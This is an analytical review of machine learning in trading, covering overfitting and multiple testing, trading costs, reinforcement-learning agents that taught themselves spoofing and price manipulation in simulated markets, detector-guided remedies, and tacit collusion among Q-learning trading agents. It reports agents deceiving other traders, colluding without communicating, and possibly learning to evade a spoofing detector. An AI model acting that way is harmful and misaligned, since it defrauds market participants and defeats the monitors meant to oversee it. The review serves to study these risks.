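*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weakens that reply. It repeated the experiment with 12,000 inputs but first subtracted each input's average, a standard step that the original study omitted. The forecasts then did no better than the average of the past twelve months' returns. Before 1975, that average was a fairly good guide to when to hold shares. From 1975 to 2020, the complex model's Sharpe ratio was about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for holding the market.

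Guo and colleagues also replaced the inputs 100 times with blocks of the same inputs from randomly chosen periods, so that the inputs no longer matched the returns. The model with the real inputs had a lower Sharpe ratio than about two-thirds of the scrambled versions.

The critics have the better case on this experiment, because a model that performs just as well with scrambled inputs has probably not found a pattern in them. The experiment also shows that a large, opaque model can end up following a simple rule that traders have known for decades. But it covered only one market index and used very short training periods, so it is weak evidence about order books, where Sirignano and Cont found that more data and larger networks both helped. Even for the stock market, a failed forecast does not prove that returns are unpredictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) tries to estimate a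 minimum for how predictable they are, allowing for what a model cannot learn from limited data.

Bigger models also have a mixed record at choosing individual shares. In *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026), adding layers reduced ordinary networks' Sharpe ratios from 1.84 to 0.89 but improved the results of a design adapted to the problem. In *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026), Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues compared 16 network designs on 15 years of daily futures prices. The best was a fairly simple one that selected its inputs and passed them to an LSTM.

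### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Luck could also explain any of these results. Researchers usually check for it with a t-statistic, which is a strategy's average profit divided by the standard error, the typical size of the error that luck causes in that average. A worthless strategy will have a t-statistic above 2 about once in 44 tries.

If a firm tests 1,000 worthless strategies that are independent of one another, about 23 will have a t-statistic above 2, and the best will typically reach about 3.2. A single worthless strategy chosen in advance would do that well by luck only about once in 1,450 tries. Over ten years of data, a t-statistic of 3.2 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 1, which would delight many investors. To keep the chance of any false discovery among the 1,000 below 5%, the firm would have to require a t-statistic of about 3.9.

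The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the result, but outsiders rarely know how many there were. Kelly's slides give a t-statistic of 2.9 for the complex model's advantage over holding the market. This is strong evidence if the researchers fixed every detail beforehand, but weaker if they chose the best version after seeing the results. Guo and colleagues point out that one favoured setting, the strength of the penalty on large weights, was chosen by looking at the full data, which no trader could have done at the time.

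Testing on later data protects against this only until developers start using the results to change the model. Each such change partly fits the model to the test data. An entire research field can do the same by reusing one benchmark. The most common benchmark for order-book models, FI-2010, covers five Finnish shares over ten trading days in 2010. Zhang and colleagues called it far too short in 2018, yet *TensorLOB* (2026), a model published in November, still uses it.

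Using the same ten days of data, Hedges (2026) found in *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction* that models tend to make smaller errors when they use more computation. Hedges screened 833 results to choose which models to study. The screening used validation data, which is good practice, but Hedges both fitted and judged the main curve on the same test days. One new model in the study beat the published record at two of four horizons, by 0.51 and 0.25 percentage points. Many researchers have tuned models on these ten days, so gains that small may not carry over to another market.

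### Why a correct forecast can lose money

A real pattern can still be worthless to a trader. Suppose the best bid is €99.99 and the best ask €100.01, and a model correctly predicts that both will rise by one cent. A trader who buys at €100.01 can then sell at only €100.00, losing one cent per share. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their trading simulation by assuming that every trade took place at the mid-price without fees. They acknowledge that assuming no fees would be unreasonable for a complete strategy.

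Costs hurt most when a model trades often. In *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026), an LSTM and a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) performed about equally well before costs. But the LSTM traded about eight times as much:

| Cost per trade | LSTM's Sharpe ratio | Transformer's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
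| 0.02% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.10% | −0.38 | about 0.50 |

*Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026) likewise found that models could rank shares well on average and still lose money after costs. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), ten of eleven stock-ranking models lost money even before costs. The other would have broken even at a cost of only 0.0049% per round trip. Averaging only the test runs that made money before costs would have made the models' break-even costs look higher, at 0.016% to 0.05%.

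Other models still perform well after realistic costs, at least on paper. The transformer in *Conditional Asset Pricing Transformer* beat simpler benchmarks after a charge of 0.2% on the amount traded. *DeePM* (2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.93 after costs for futures trading from 2010 to 2025. Over sixteen years, this corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.7, more than the best of 1,000 worthless strategies would usually reach. However, this result is for the best version of the model, so luck may have helped somewhat.

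Profits can also shrink once other traders find the same pattern, because their buying pushes up the price before the expected rise. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated this with programs whose trades in ten American shares affected the prices. The trading removed part of the predictability the programs were exploiting. When many programs learned at once, their random experiments also made prices noisier, and they all learned less well. Historical prices do not react to new orders, so a test on them cannot show either effect and will tend to overstate the profit.

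Sometimes the market changes. The average of the past year's returns was a useful guide before 1975 but not afterwards, and no one could have predicted from the earlier data when it would stop working. The order-book patterns that Sirignano and Cont found were more durable. Networks trained on 19 months of data were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than networks trained on only the latest month. But a forecast can stay accurate and stop being profitable, for instance because faster traders act on it first.

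### Why it matters that nobody can explain a pattern

A pattern with a given t-statistic can deserve more trust if there was already a good reason to expect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm tests 1,000 signals that a program found without any reason behind them, and only ten are real. If the test requires a t-statistic above 2 and detects 80% of real signals, eight real ones will pass, along with about 23 worthless ones that pass by luck. Only about a quarter of the signals that pass are real. If the firm instead tests 1,000 signals that economists had good reasons to expect, and 300 are real, about 240 real ones and 16 worthless ones will pass, so about 94% of those that pass are real.

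A good explanation also suggests further tests. If a share rises because index funds have to buy it on a certain date, the effect should appear around that date, occur in other indexes, and be larger when the funds are larger. Researchers can derive fewer such predictions from a pattern that exists only as weights in a network. But explanations can also mislead, because people easily invent a plausible story for a pattern they have already seen.

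New data can partly replace an explanation of why a signal works, which helps to justify Renaissance's use of unexplained signals. A high-frequency firm can collect data from 40,000 new trades quickly, but a model that makes one bet a month on the whole market would need more than 3,000 years to make as many bets. Betting on 1,000 shares at once provides less evidence than 1,000 independent bets would, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

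The lack of an explanation also makes it hard to know when to stop trading on a pattern. If the index funds announce that they will buy on a different date, a firm that understands the pattern can change its trades the same day. A firm using an unexplained pattern that is right 50.5% of the time can judge it only by its results, and would learn very little from a loss over the last 1,000 trades.

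## Can a trading agent teach itself a strategy that nobody designed?

In simulated markets, trading agents rewarded only for profit have learned to spoof, or to push up a price before selling, without anyone programming them to do so. However, people had already used nearly all of these strategies, and most of the agents practised against simulated traders that never adapted to the manipulation. The experiments are good evidence that a firm could build a manipulative agent by accident, but much weaker evidence that an agent could find a strategy no person would have thought of.

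### Why profit can reward moving a price

Unlike a forecasting model, a trading agent trained on profit can gain by moving the price, because other traders see its orders and react. Suppose an agent holds 100 shares that it could sell at once for €99.99 each. It places a large order to buy at €99.98. Other programs treat this as a sign of demand and raise their bids to €100.01. The agent sells to them and cancels the large order, earning €2 more than if it had sold at once.

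Although the large order never traded, Q-learning credits it with the later profit, so the estimated value of placing such an order rises. The formula does not distinguish profit made by predicting other traders from profit made by misleading them.

An agent can teach itself such a strategy only if it can place and cancel orders, other traders react to those orders, and it experiences those reactions in training. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) showed how much the last condition matters. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable of many candidate strategies, recombines them, changes them at random and repeats. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing.

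In one version, 900 simulated traders responded to the program's trades. After 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates each, the winning program bought heavily near the start, which pushed prices up. Trend-following traders kept the rise going, and the program sold at the higher prices. In the other version, the program's trades had no effect on prices, as in a test on historical data. The winner in that version bought shares mostly because they were cheap compared with their underlying value.

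A program that trains only on recorded prices cannot discover that its own orders move prices. But developers have a good reason to train agents in markets that react to their orders, since tests on historical prices tend to overstate profits. The more accurately a simulator reproduces other traders' reactions, the more an agent can learn about exploiting those reactions.

Real traders seem to respond to a lopsided order book. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) measured this on Nasdaq. When more than twice as many Apple shares were waiting at the best bid as at the best ask, traders bought about 33 shares per second with market orders. When the imbalance ran the other way, they bought about nine. Some of that difference may come from news that affects both waiting orders and market orders, so a fake order might have a smaller effect than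 these figures suggest.

Cartea and colleagues then worked out mathematically when spoofing is the best strategy for a market maker who wants profit but dislikes holding many shares. The market maker's algorithm can place only ordinary orders, some of them large. It has no separate "spoof" action, because spoofing consists of a large order on one side of the book followed by an order on the other.

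The main conditions are that a waiting sell order is more likely to trade than a waiting buy order when buyers dominate the book, and that the reverse holds when sellers dominate. If large orders can also tilt the book, there is some range of risk tolerance in which any algorithm that finds the best strategy will spoof. All six Nasdaq stocks in the test met these conditions. The proof shows that ordinary features of an order book can create an incentive to spoof, but not that real market makers' risk tolerance falls in that range or that their algorithms find the best strategy.

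### Byrd's spoofing experiment

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a program would discover spoofing by trial and error. The simulated market had 500 "zero-intelligence" traders, who placed random orders around a private valuation, and 500 value traders, who bought below their own estimate of the asset's worth and sold above it. Ten fast traders predicted price movements from the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book.

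Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, placed buy orders just below the best bid, waited for others to push up the price, then sold the shares and cancelled its orders. The ten order-book traders lost money to it. The other two groups did slightly better than before, presumably because the order-book traders had been exploiting them.

Next, Byrd trained a neural network to detect spoofing, using 2,611,707 sequences of 20 actions each, about 3.2% of which came from the spoofer. Buying shares, placing more buy orders, selling the shares and then cancelling the buy orders looks like spoofing, but the same actions in a different sequence may be innocent. The final detector used only whether each action was on the buy or sell side and whether it was an order or a cancellation. On roughly 522,000 sequences it had not trained on, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.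 This was a fairly easy test, because all the spoofing came from variations of one hand-written program.

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent. It observed up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether it had unfilled orders. It could buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell its shares, cancel its orders, replace them at a new price or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each position it closed, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Seven yes-or-no facts give 128 possible states, so with six actions its table of learned values had at most 768 entries.

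After ten simulated days of training, the agent was spoofing. Its average detector score was 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.842 for a hand-written spoofing rule that used the same actions. A version that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing scored almost zero and made about $405 a day. The spoofing agent's average daily profit was $23,644 with waiting orders of 750 shares, peaked at $120,997 with 1,500, and fell to $61,764 with 2,500.

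### What Byrd's two remedies removed

The first remedy reduced the reward for a profitable trade according to the detector's score, D:

$$\text{new reward} = \text{profit}\times(1-D)$$

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.8 would therefore count as only $200. The second remedy left the reward alone and changed how the agent chose its next action. The agent normally picked actions at random, but favoured those with higher estimated values. Byrd added each possible action to the agent's recent history, asked the detector to score the result, and adjusted the probabilities:

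$$P(a) \propto e^{\,Q(a)\,(1-D(a))}$$

Suppose spoofing has a value of 2 and an honest action has a value of 1. Without the detector, the agent spoofs 73% of the time. If spoofing scores 0.9 and the honest action scores 0, its adjusted value is 0.2 and the agent spoofs 31% of the time. (The formula works badly for actions with negative values, because a high score moves those values closer to zero and makes the actions more attractive.)

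Byrd compared both remedies with the 2,500-share version of the spoofing agent:

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's average daily profit | Order-book traders' average daily result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner without waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 (all sizes) | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
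| Same, with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Same, with adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

On these figures, the remedies preserved about a third of the spoofing agent's profit, and less than a fifth of its best result, $120,997. They also eliminated the agent's rare but enormous losses, which probably occurred when someone traded against its fake orders.

Byrd concludes that the agents with these remedies made good profits without learning to spoof. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because Byrd used the same detector to guide the agents and to score them. An agent guided this way might stop spoofing, or it might learn to spoof in a way the detector misses. The order-book traders still lost nearly 50 times as much to these agents as to the learner that could not place waiting orders, which points towards undetected spoofing. But the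 agents may also have earned some of their money legitimately by offering to buy below the current price, which that learner could not do. Byrd reports the agents' profits but not their trades, and acknowledges that such guidance can only prevent behaviour that the detector recognises.

### How much the researchers built in

Other experiments differ in how much of the manipulation the researchers supplied. In *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), they supplied nearly all of it. The trader moves around a small grid whose squares represent levels of portfolio growth, and a blocked square represents a contract that nobody will sell. The trader can buy and sell honestly or use ready-made manipulative actions that can move the block. From one square, it can reach the target in two steps by spoofing or four by trading honestly.

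Martínez-Miranda and colleagues knew every rule of their model, so they computed the best strategy directly. Their results therefore show when spoofing pays, but not whether an agent would invent it. Raising the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53 made honest trading the best choice everywhere in the model, but cutting the chance that manipulation worked to 50% or even 10% did not. However, the model charges the extra 3.53 as a fine every time. If supervisors caught only one spoofer in ten, the fine would have to be about 35 to have the same average effect.

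In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) gave their agent no manipulative actions but chose a market where manipulation was possible. The agent had 21 steps to buy and sell one asset and had to finish with none of it. An order ten times as large had only about 1.26 times the lasting effect on the price, so many small purchases pushed the price up much further than one large sale pushed it down.

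For example, with their parameters and prices in units of 0.0001, an agent buys 0.1 units of the asset in each of the first 20 steps, which raises the price by about 15.9, and then sells everything in the last step. After trading costs, it pays an average of 7.8 above the starting price and receives 9.9 above it, for a total profit of about 4 on the two units. Larger trades can lose money because trading costs soon grow faster than the effect on the price.

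Tsaknaki and colleagues did not tell the agent any of this. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for 20 steps and sold in the last, and it made a statistically significant profit in 1,000 test rounds when volatility was low or moderate. Neither the agent nor two strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market's rules made a statistically significant profit at a volatility estimated from Microsoft shares. If the agent's true profit per round were the same as at lower volatility, it would need about 30,000 rounds to produce a t-statistic of 2.

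The set-up also helped the agent find the pattern. The reward formula counted the value of purchases as positive, which pushed the agent towards buying. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, it sold first. The agent also had to hold nothing at the last step, so it had to sell whatever it had bought. The experiment shows that a learning agent can end up with a profitable manipulation, but it is weaker evidence of whether the agent would have looked for one without that help.

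In some schemes, the agent profits outside the market in which it trades. A financial benchmark is a published price or rate that determines payments on other contracts. Suppose a trader loses €600 by pushing a benchmark up one cent, but gains €1,000 on a contract tied to it. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a trader that the researchers gave such outside holdings, and therefore an incentive to manipulate the benchmark. Some of its strategies were generated by deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained significantly through the benchmark, at the expense of anyone holding the opposite side of those contracts.

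In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) connected a trading agent to a language model. One of the agent's controls set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set how positive or negative a social media post about the stock would be. The language model wrote the post. A simpler simulated trader read the posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their overall sentiment. Byrd gave the agent only the goal of maximising its reward and no information about what its controls meant.

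With the posts, the agent's average daily profit across nine securities rose from about $533 to $803, and the trader who read them lost somewhat more than before. Byrd interprets this as learned manipulation. But results varied so much between trials that the $270 improvement has a t-statistic of only about 1.4 if the 180 trials in each condition were independent. A comparison matched by stock and day could be more precise. Byrd measured the effect only on the training periods, so it may not carry over to new days.

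Of all these researchers, Mizuta gave the program the fewest hints, since any trader buys, sells and waits. But the simulated traders were very susceptible to trends, because Mizuta drew the weight they gave to recent price changes from a range of 0 to 100 and the weight they gave to underlying value from a range of 0 to 1. Every candidate also faced the same random events, so the winning list suited that one sequence of events. Mizuta ran the whole search only once. As Mizuta argues, one success is enough to show that such a discovery is possible, but it doesn't show how likely the discovery is.

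### From simulators to real markets

Byrd acknowledges that it is difficult to show that a simulated market is an adequate substitute for a real one. Researchers often check whether the simulated prices have the same statistical features as real prices. The prices in Mizuta's simulation did, with extreme movements more common than in a normal distribution and volatile periods that tended to cluster. But a simulator can pass this test even if its traders respond to a manipulator in ways that no real trader would.

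In Byrd's spoofing experiment, the order-book traders lost an average of $756,587 a day in one set-up but kept using the same strategy. A real firm would soon change its program or switch it off. The experimental agent could also reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the order-book traders needed at least 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long. This speed advantage presumably made it easier for the agent to cancel fake orders before anyone could trade against them.

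Still, real traders do fall for spoofing. Cartea and colleagues cite research that used data identifying individual traders on the Korea Exchange and found that spoofers made substantial extra profits. According to Byrd, the American futures regulator resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one settlement of $920 million. Deception can probably be profitable in real markets, as it is in the simulations, but the simulated profits may be far too large and last far too long.

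*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, concludes from simulation studies that spoofing by AI agents "arises often". That may be true in simulators that researchers built to study spoofing, but such simulations are weak evidence of how often it happens in real markets. None of the studies discussed here identifies a real trading agent that taught itself to manipulate prices. Cartea and colleagues used real data, but only to test whether conditions favoured spoofing.

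Such a case would be hard to prove. Public order-book data do not show which orders came from the same trader. Even with that information, an investigator would need the agent's training records to tell whether it had learned to spoof by itself or somebody had programmed it to. The lack of a case in these studies is therefore weak evidence that it has never happened. (Whether unintended spoofing would be illegal is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

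### Would anyone have thought of it?

The claim that no human could conceive of a strategy is almost impossible to test, because anyone who can describe the strategy has conceived of it. As a more practical test, researchers could give experienced traders the same market rules and possible actions as the agent before training it, and ask them to list every profitable strategy they can think of. If the agent then found a strategy that was neither on their lists nor in published research, it would be new in a meaningful sense. If the traders still couldn't explain why it worked after studying every order, it would also be beyond their understanding, at least for now.

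Byrd, Mizuta, and Tsaknaki and colleagues looked only for abuses they already knew, so anything they found was bound to be a rediscovery. Byrd's detector was trained on a hand-written spoofer and might give a low score to an unfamiliar kind of manipulation. A new strategy would probably first appear as unexplained profit, like the earnings of Byrd's agents under the two remedies. Those earnings may have a mundane explanation, but someone would have to examine the trades to find it.

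The closest thing to a new idea comes from Cartea and colleagues. Spoofers normally hope that nobody will trade against their fake orders, but in some conditions a market maker's best strategy is to place a large buy order and hope that it fills. The order makes the book look full of buyers, so the market maker can quickly resell the shares at the ask and earn the spread. Cartea and colleagues knew of no earlier research that treated this as a purpose of spoofing. It arguably isn't spoofing under the usual definition, which requires an intention to cancel. But they derived the strategy mathematically and explained it in a few sentences, so people could conceive of it even though it was unfamiliar.

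An agent can also seem more inventive than it was. *The Agentic Regulator* describes a model that learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making. According to Byrd, that model came from a 2020 experiment in which Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman deliberately trained a spoofer to evade a detector while training the detector to catch it.

These agents had little scope to develop unexpected strategies. A table with 768 entries cannot represent a very elaborate strategy, and most of the agents traded a single asset. A more capable agent that traded hundreds of assets on several venues would have far more options, so the familiar strategies found in these small experiments are not a good guide to what it might find.

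People who expect such surprises often point to the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. One of its moves was so strange that some commentators first took it for a mistake, and AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. This shows that a learning program can find a good action that experts would dismiss. But experts later explained why the move worked, and professionals have since adopted many ideas from Go programs.

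Such discoveries are also much easier to make in Go than in trading. The rules of Go are fixed and complete, so a program can practise millions of times on the same game it will later play. If it practises against copies of itself, its opponents improve along with it, and tricks that work only on weak players stop working. The simulated traders in these experiments mostly followed fixed strategies, so an agent could keep relying on their mistakes. Every game of Go also ends in a clear result, while a trader may need tens of thousands of trades to distinguish a small advantage from luck.

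The comparison works best for the parts of a market that have exact rules. A venue's order-matching rules, for example, determine which of two orders at the same price trades first. A simulator can copy those rules perfectly, and an agent might find a use for them that the rules' designers never considered. Whether that use made money would still depend on how other traders responded, which a simulator can only estimate.

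## What can several learning agents do to a market without agreeing on anything?

In simulated markets, trading agents that never communicate have learned to hold back from competing with one another. Agents that can plan ahead have learned to inflate a price together and then sell. Even without such strategies, agents could make a crash worse by reacting to the same news in the same way. The evidence so far comes from theory and simulation. The little market data available shows neither learned collusion nor clear herding by learning agents.

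### Why restraint can pay

Competitors can sometimes avoid competing without making an agreement. Suppose two traders each earn 10 a period if both hold back and 8 if both compete. A trader who competes while the other holds back earns 15 in that period. Under a trigger strategy, each trader holds back until the other competes, then competes forever.

A trader who always holds back earns 10 every period, while one who breaks ranks earns 15 once and 8 from then on. With a discount factor of γ, restraint pays at least as well as breaking ranks if

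$$\frac{10}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 15 + \frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is true when γ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. Breaking ranks gains 5 now but loses 2 in every later period. With γ = 0.95, those later losses are worth 38 today, so restraint pays easily. With γ = 0.5, they are worth only 2, and a trader does better by breaking ranks.

This assumes that each trader can see what the other did. In most markets a trader sees only the price, which someone else's order could also have moved. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that traders can react to the price instead, all competing for a while whenever it moves too far and then returning to restraint. Some of these spells of competition will follow bad luck rather than a breach, but without such spells nobody would have a reason to hold back.

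### The simulated market

Algorithmic collusion occurs when learning programs earn more than competition would allow, without agreeing or communicating. Dou and colleagues looked for it in an extended version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 market model. In each period a new asset trades and then expires, like an option on its last day. Two speculators know what the asset will be worth, and noise traders buy or sell at random.

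Other investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, as a pension fund hedging a short-term risk might. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent them. It sets the price mainly to keep its own position small, and partly to stay close to the asset's likely value.

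In the main version, each unit that the speculators buy raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average and there is no noise. The formulas then give these results:

| Behaviour | Units each speculator buys | Rise in price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 |
| Cartel | 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 |
| One speculator breaks ranks | 187.5 and 125 | 0.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

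Even when speculators compete, each limits its purchases slightly because they raise the price it pays. Members of a cartel limit their purchases more because they also take into account how those purchases raise the price for other members.

A speculator that breaks ranks gains 7.8 once, then loses 6.9 in each later period of competition. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Dou and colleagues used, the present value of the loss is 6.6 for one period, which is too little to deter a breach, and 12.9 for two. Two periods of punishment are therefore enough in this simplified case.

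Dou and colleagues replaced the two speculators with Q-learning agents that remembered only the previous period's price and value. The agents acted at random at first and gradually relied more on what they had learned. Each experiment had 1,000 runs, and each run continued until neither agent had changed its strategy for a million periods.

The main measure was how much of the gap between competitive profit and cartel profit the agents captured:

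$$\Delta = \frac{\text{agents' profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{cartel profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

With little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75. But in this market a cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors, so the agents' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Quoting Δ alone makes the effect sound much larger than it was.

The effect on prices can be larger than the effect on profits. If both speculators in the example always traded at Δ = 0.75, each would buy about 146 units and the price would rise by 0.58. This would leave the price 0.42 below the asset's value, compared with 0.33 under competition, a 25% larger error. In the simulations, more collusion was also associated with less accurate prices and lower liquidity. Prices also became less informative, because the speculators' orders, which reflect real knowledge, made up a smaller share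 of trading.

### When noise is low, the price becomes a trigger

The agents learned something close to Green and Porter's scheme, although neither modeled the other. Early in training, when both acted mostly at random, large orders looked profitable. As they acted less randomly, both kept placing large orders, earned little, and gradually lowered their estimates of what those orders were worth.

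Through occasional experiments, the agents then learned that small orders earned more after moderate price movements. Small orders also kept the next price movement moderate, so the same situation kept recurring and the estimates for small orders rose. After a strong price movement, large orders still had the highest estimated value, so both agents went back to them. Economists call this response punishment, though each program was only choosing the order size with the highest estimate in its table.

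Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. When the extra order was about 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by roughly the same amount in all three cases. If the agents had simply reacted to the price, they should have reacted more to bigger shocks. The similar responses suggest that the agents react this way once a shock passes a threshold.

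In another test, the researchers forced one agent to place a larger order for a single period. That agent gained and the other lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the previous price from the information the agents received. The extra profit disappeared, as expected if the price was the trigger.

A price can act as a trigger only if it reveals what the other speculator did. In the example, a speculator who deviates raises the price by an extra 0.125. Noise traders typically move the price by only about 0.0002 in the low-noise market, so the deviation is obvious, but by 0.2 in the high-noise market, which is enough to hide it.

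Price triggers also fail when few investors ignore news. The market maker then focuses on working out the asset's value from the orders, so speculators have to hide their knowledge among the noise traders' orders. Less noise does little to make the triggers work, because speculators respond by trading less. Dou and colleagues proved that price triggers cannot sustain restraint among fully rational speculators in either of these markets.

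### When noise is high, agents discard a good strategy

In the noisy market, the agents still earned more than competing traders would, but through a much less sophisticated process. They learned to avoid aggressive trading because it had produced a few bad results.

In an invented example, an aggressive order earns either 30 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 10, while a cautious order always earns 8. An agent starts with the correct estimates and a learning rate of 0.5. For simplicity, it considers only the immediate reward from each order. One loss lowers its estimate for the aggressive order to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. The agent now prefers the cautious order and will not discover its mistake unless it happens to try the aggressive order again.

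A win raises the estimate to 20, so the agent keeps placing aggressive orders. But the next loss can lower it to 5, which is again below 8. The agent corrects an overestimate by continuing to try the action, but it rarely tries an action it underestimates, so that error tends to persist. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. Their learning rate was only 0.01, so a single loss mattered much less than in the example, but the noise was large enough to produce the same bias.

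When both agents make this mistake, each benefits from the other's caution. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a period, it earned more at the other's expense. The other agent did not react afterwards, and the first returned to its cautious strategy. Making the agents more or less patient, by changing the discount factor, also made little difference, whereas in the low-noise market more patient agents colluded more. So the agents were not holding back because they feared later consequences.

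Dou and colleagues call the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". They acknowledge that some economists would not call the second one collusion, because no agent is punished for deviating. The distinction matters for prevention, because giving the agents less memory might stop them from using price triggers but could make the learning bias worse.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a talk for a European Central Bank forum, summarises the results as collusion at low and high noise but not in between. The original paper claims more broadly that the agents earned significantly more than competitors at every noise level. In both accounts, the extra profit was smallest at intermediate levels, where neither route worked well.

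The people who paid for these profits differed from market to market:

| Who ignores news | Typical noise order | Average profit of each agent | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many investors | 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Many investors | 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many investors | 250 | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few investors | 2 | 0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Collusion caused only part of these losses. In the first market, two competing speculators would have earned about 98 between them, so collusion cost the other investors about 10 more.

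### Agents that inflate a price together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the second paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, describes a simulated market with agents that can plan. The agents in the first paper learn only from what has already happened to them, while planning agents also estimate how their trades will affect later prices. The market also includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen, and traders who bet against wrong prices but have limited means to correct them.

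Suppose good news raises the value of a share from €100 to €102. Two agents buy aggressively at the same time, and trend followers join in until the price reaches €110. The agents then sell together to the trend followers, and the price falls back to €102. The numbers are invented, but the simulated agents followed this pattern, amplifying a real change in value and profiting at the trend followers' expense. They could also push a price too low.

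This plan is harder to coordinate than simple restraint. Once the price is €110, each agent would like to sell first and leave the other to sell at €106. If each expects the other to do this, each will want to sell even earlier, and the plan may collapse before it starts. Economists call this time inconsistency, because a plan that was attractive at the start is no longer attractive when it's time to carry it out.

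Punishment is also weak, because if one agent doesn't help push up the price, no large bubble forms and the other agent has little future profit to withhold. The planning agents still learned to coordinate when trend following was strong. They used what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which Goldstein says are similar to the simple triggers but more complex. Agents without the planning ability did not follow this pattern.

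Mizuta's program had already learned to push up a price and sell to trend followers by itself. The new result is that several agents can share this strategy, even though each would gain by betraying the others. This is more worrying than restraint because it makes prices more volatile, whereas restraint mainly makes them less accurate. However, the strategy depends on trend followers who keep buying as the price rises, and real ones might change their methods or run out of money.

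### Is this just how markets work?

The columnist Aaron Brown has objected that the behaviour in the first paper is ordinary in markets. The objection has some merit, because large traders limit their orders to avoid moving the price, and many trade less after losses. A supervisor who saw only cautious trading would have no reason to suspect collusion.

But Dou and colleagues had already allowed for ordinary caution, because their competitive speculators also take their own effect on the price into account. The agents held back more than those speculators did. In the low-noise market, their extra profit also depended on seeing the previous price, which ordinary caution would not explain. Brown's objection is stronger for the high-noise market, where each agent would have been just as cautious if the other had never reacted to anything, so "collusion" there describes the result rather than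 the behaviour.

Other critics could object that the agents were very simple and that a better program would exploit their caution. An earlier version of the paper argues in reply that a firm might choose not to upgrade, because its rivals would then upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This seems to overestimate the firms' restraint. Trading firms spend heavily on faster connections and better forecasts even though their rivals do the same. A firm that upgraded could also profit for some time before its rivals noticed.

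The effect of more capable agents on collusion probably depends on the market. When Dou and colleagues gave the agents more information, such as a longer history of prices, collusion through price triggers became stronger. But more careful learning should reduce the bias that produces collusion in noisy markets.

The amount of training is a more serious problem. The agents needed about 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period per second during normal American trading hours, that would take three to 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulators, where long training runs are cheap.

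In the experiments, the agents learned together, so each adapted to the agent it would later trade with. Real firms would presumably train their agents separately, so the agents would first meet in the market. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn studied a similar problem in 2022 with programs that set retail prices. Collusion consistently broke down when the programs were tested outside their training setting, although restricting their strategies could make it more robust. This suggests that collusion is more likely if firms buy similar agents from one supplier or let their agents keep learning in the real market.

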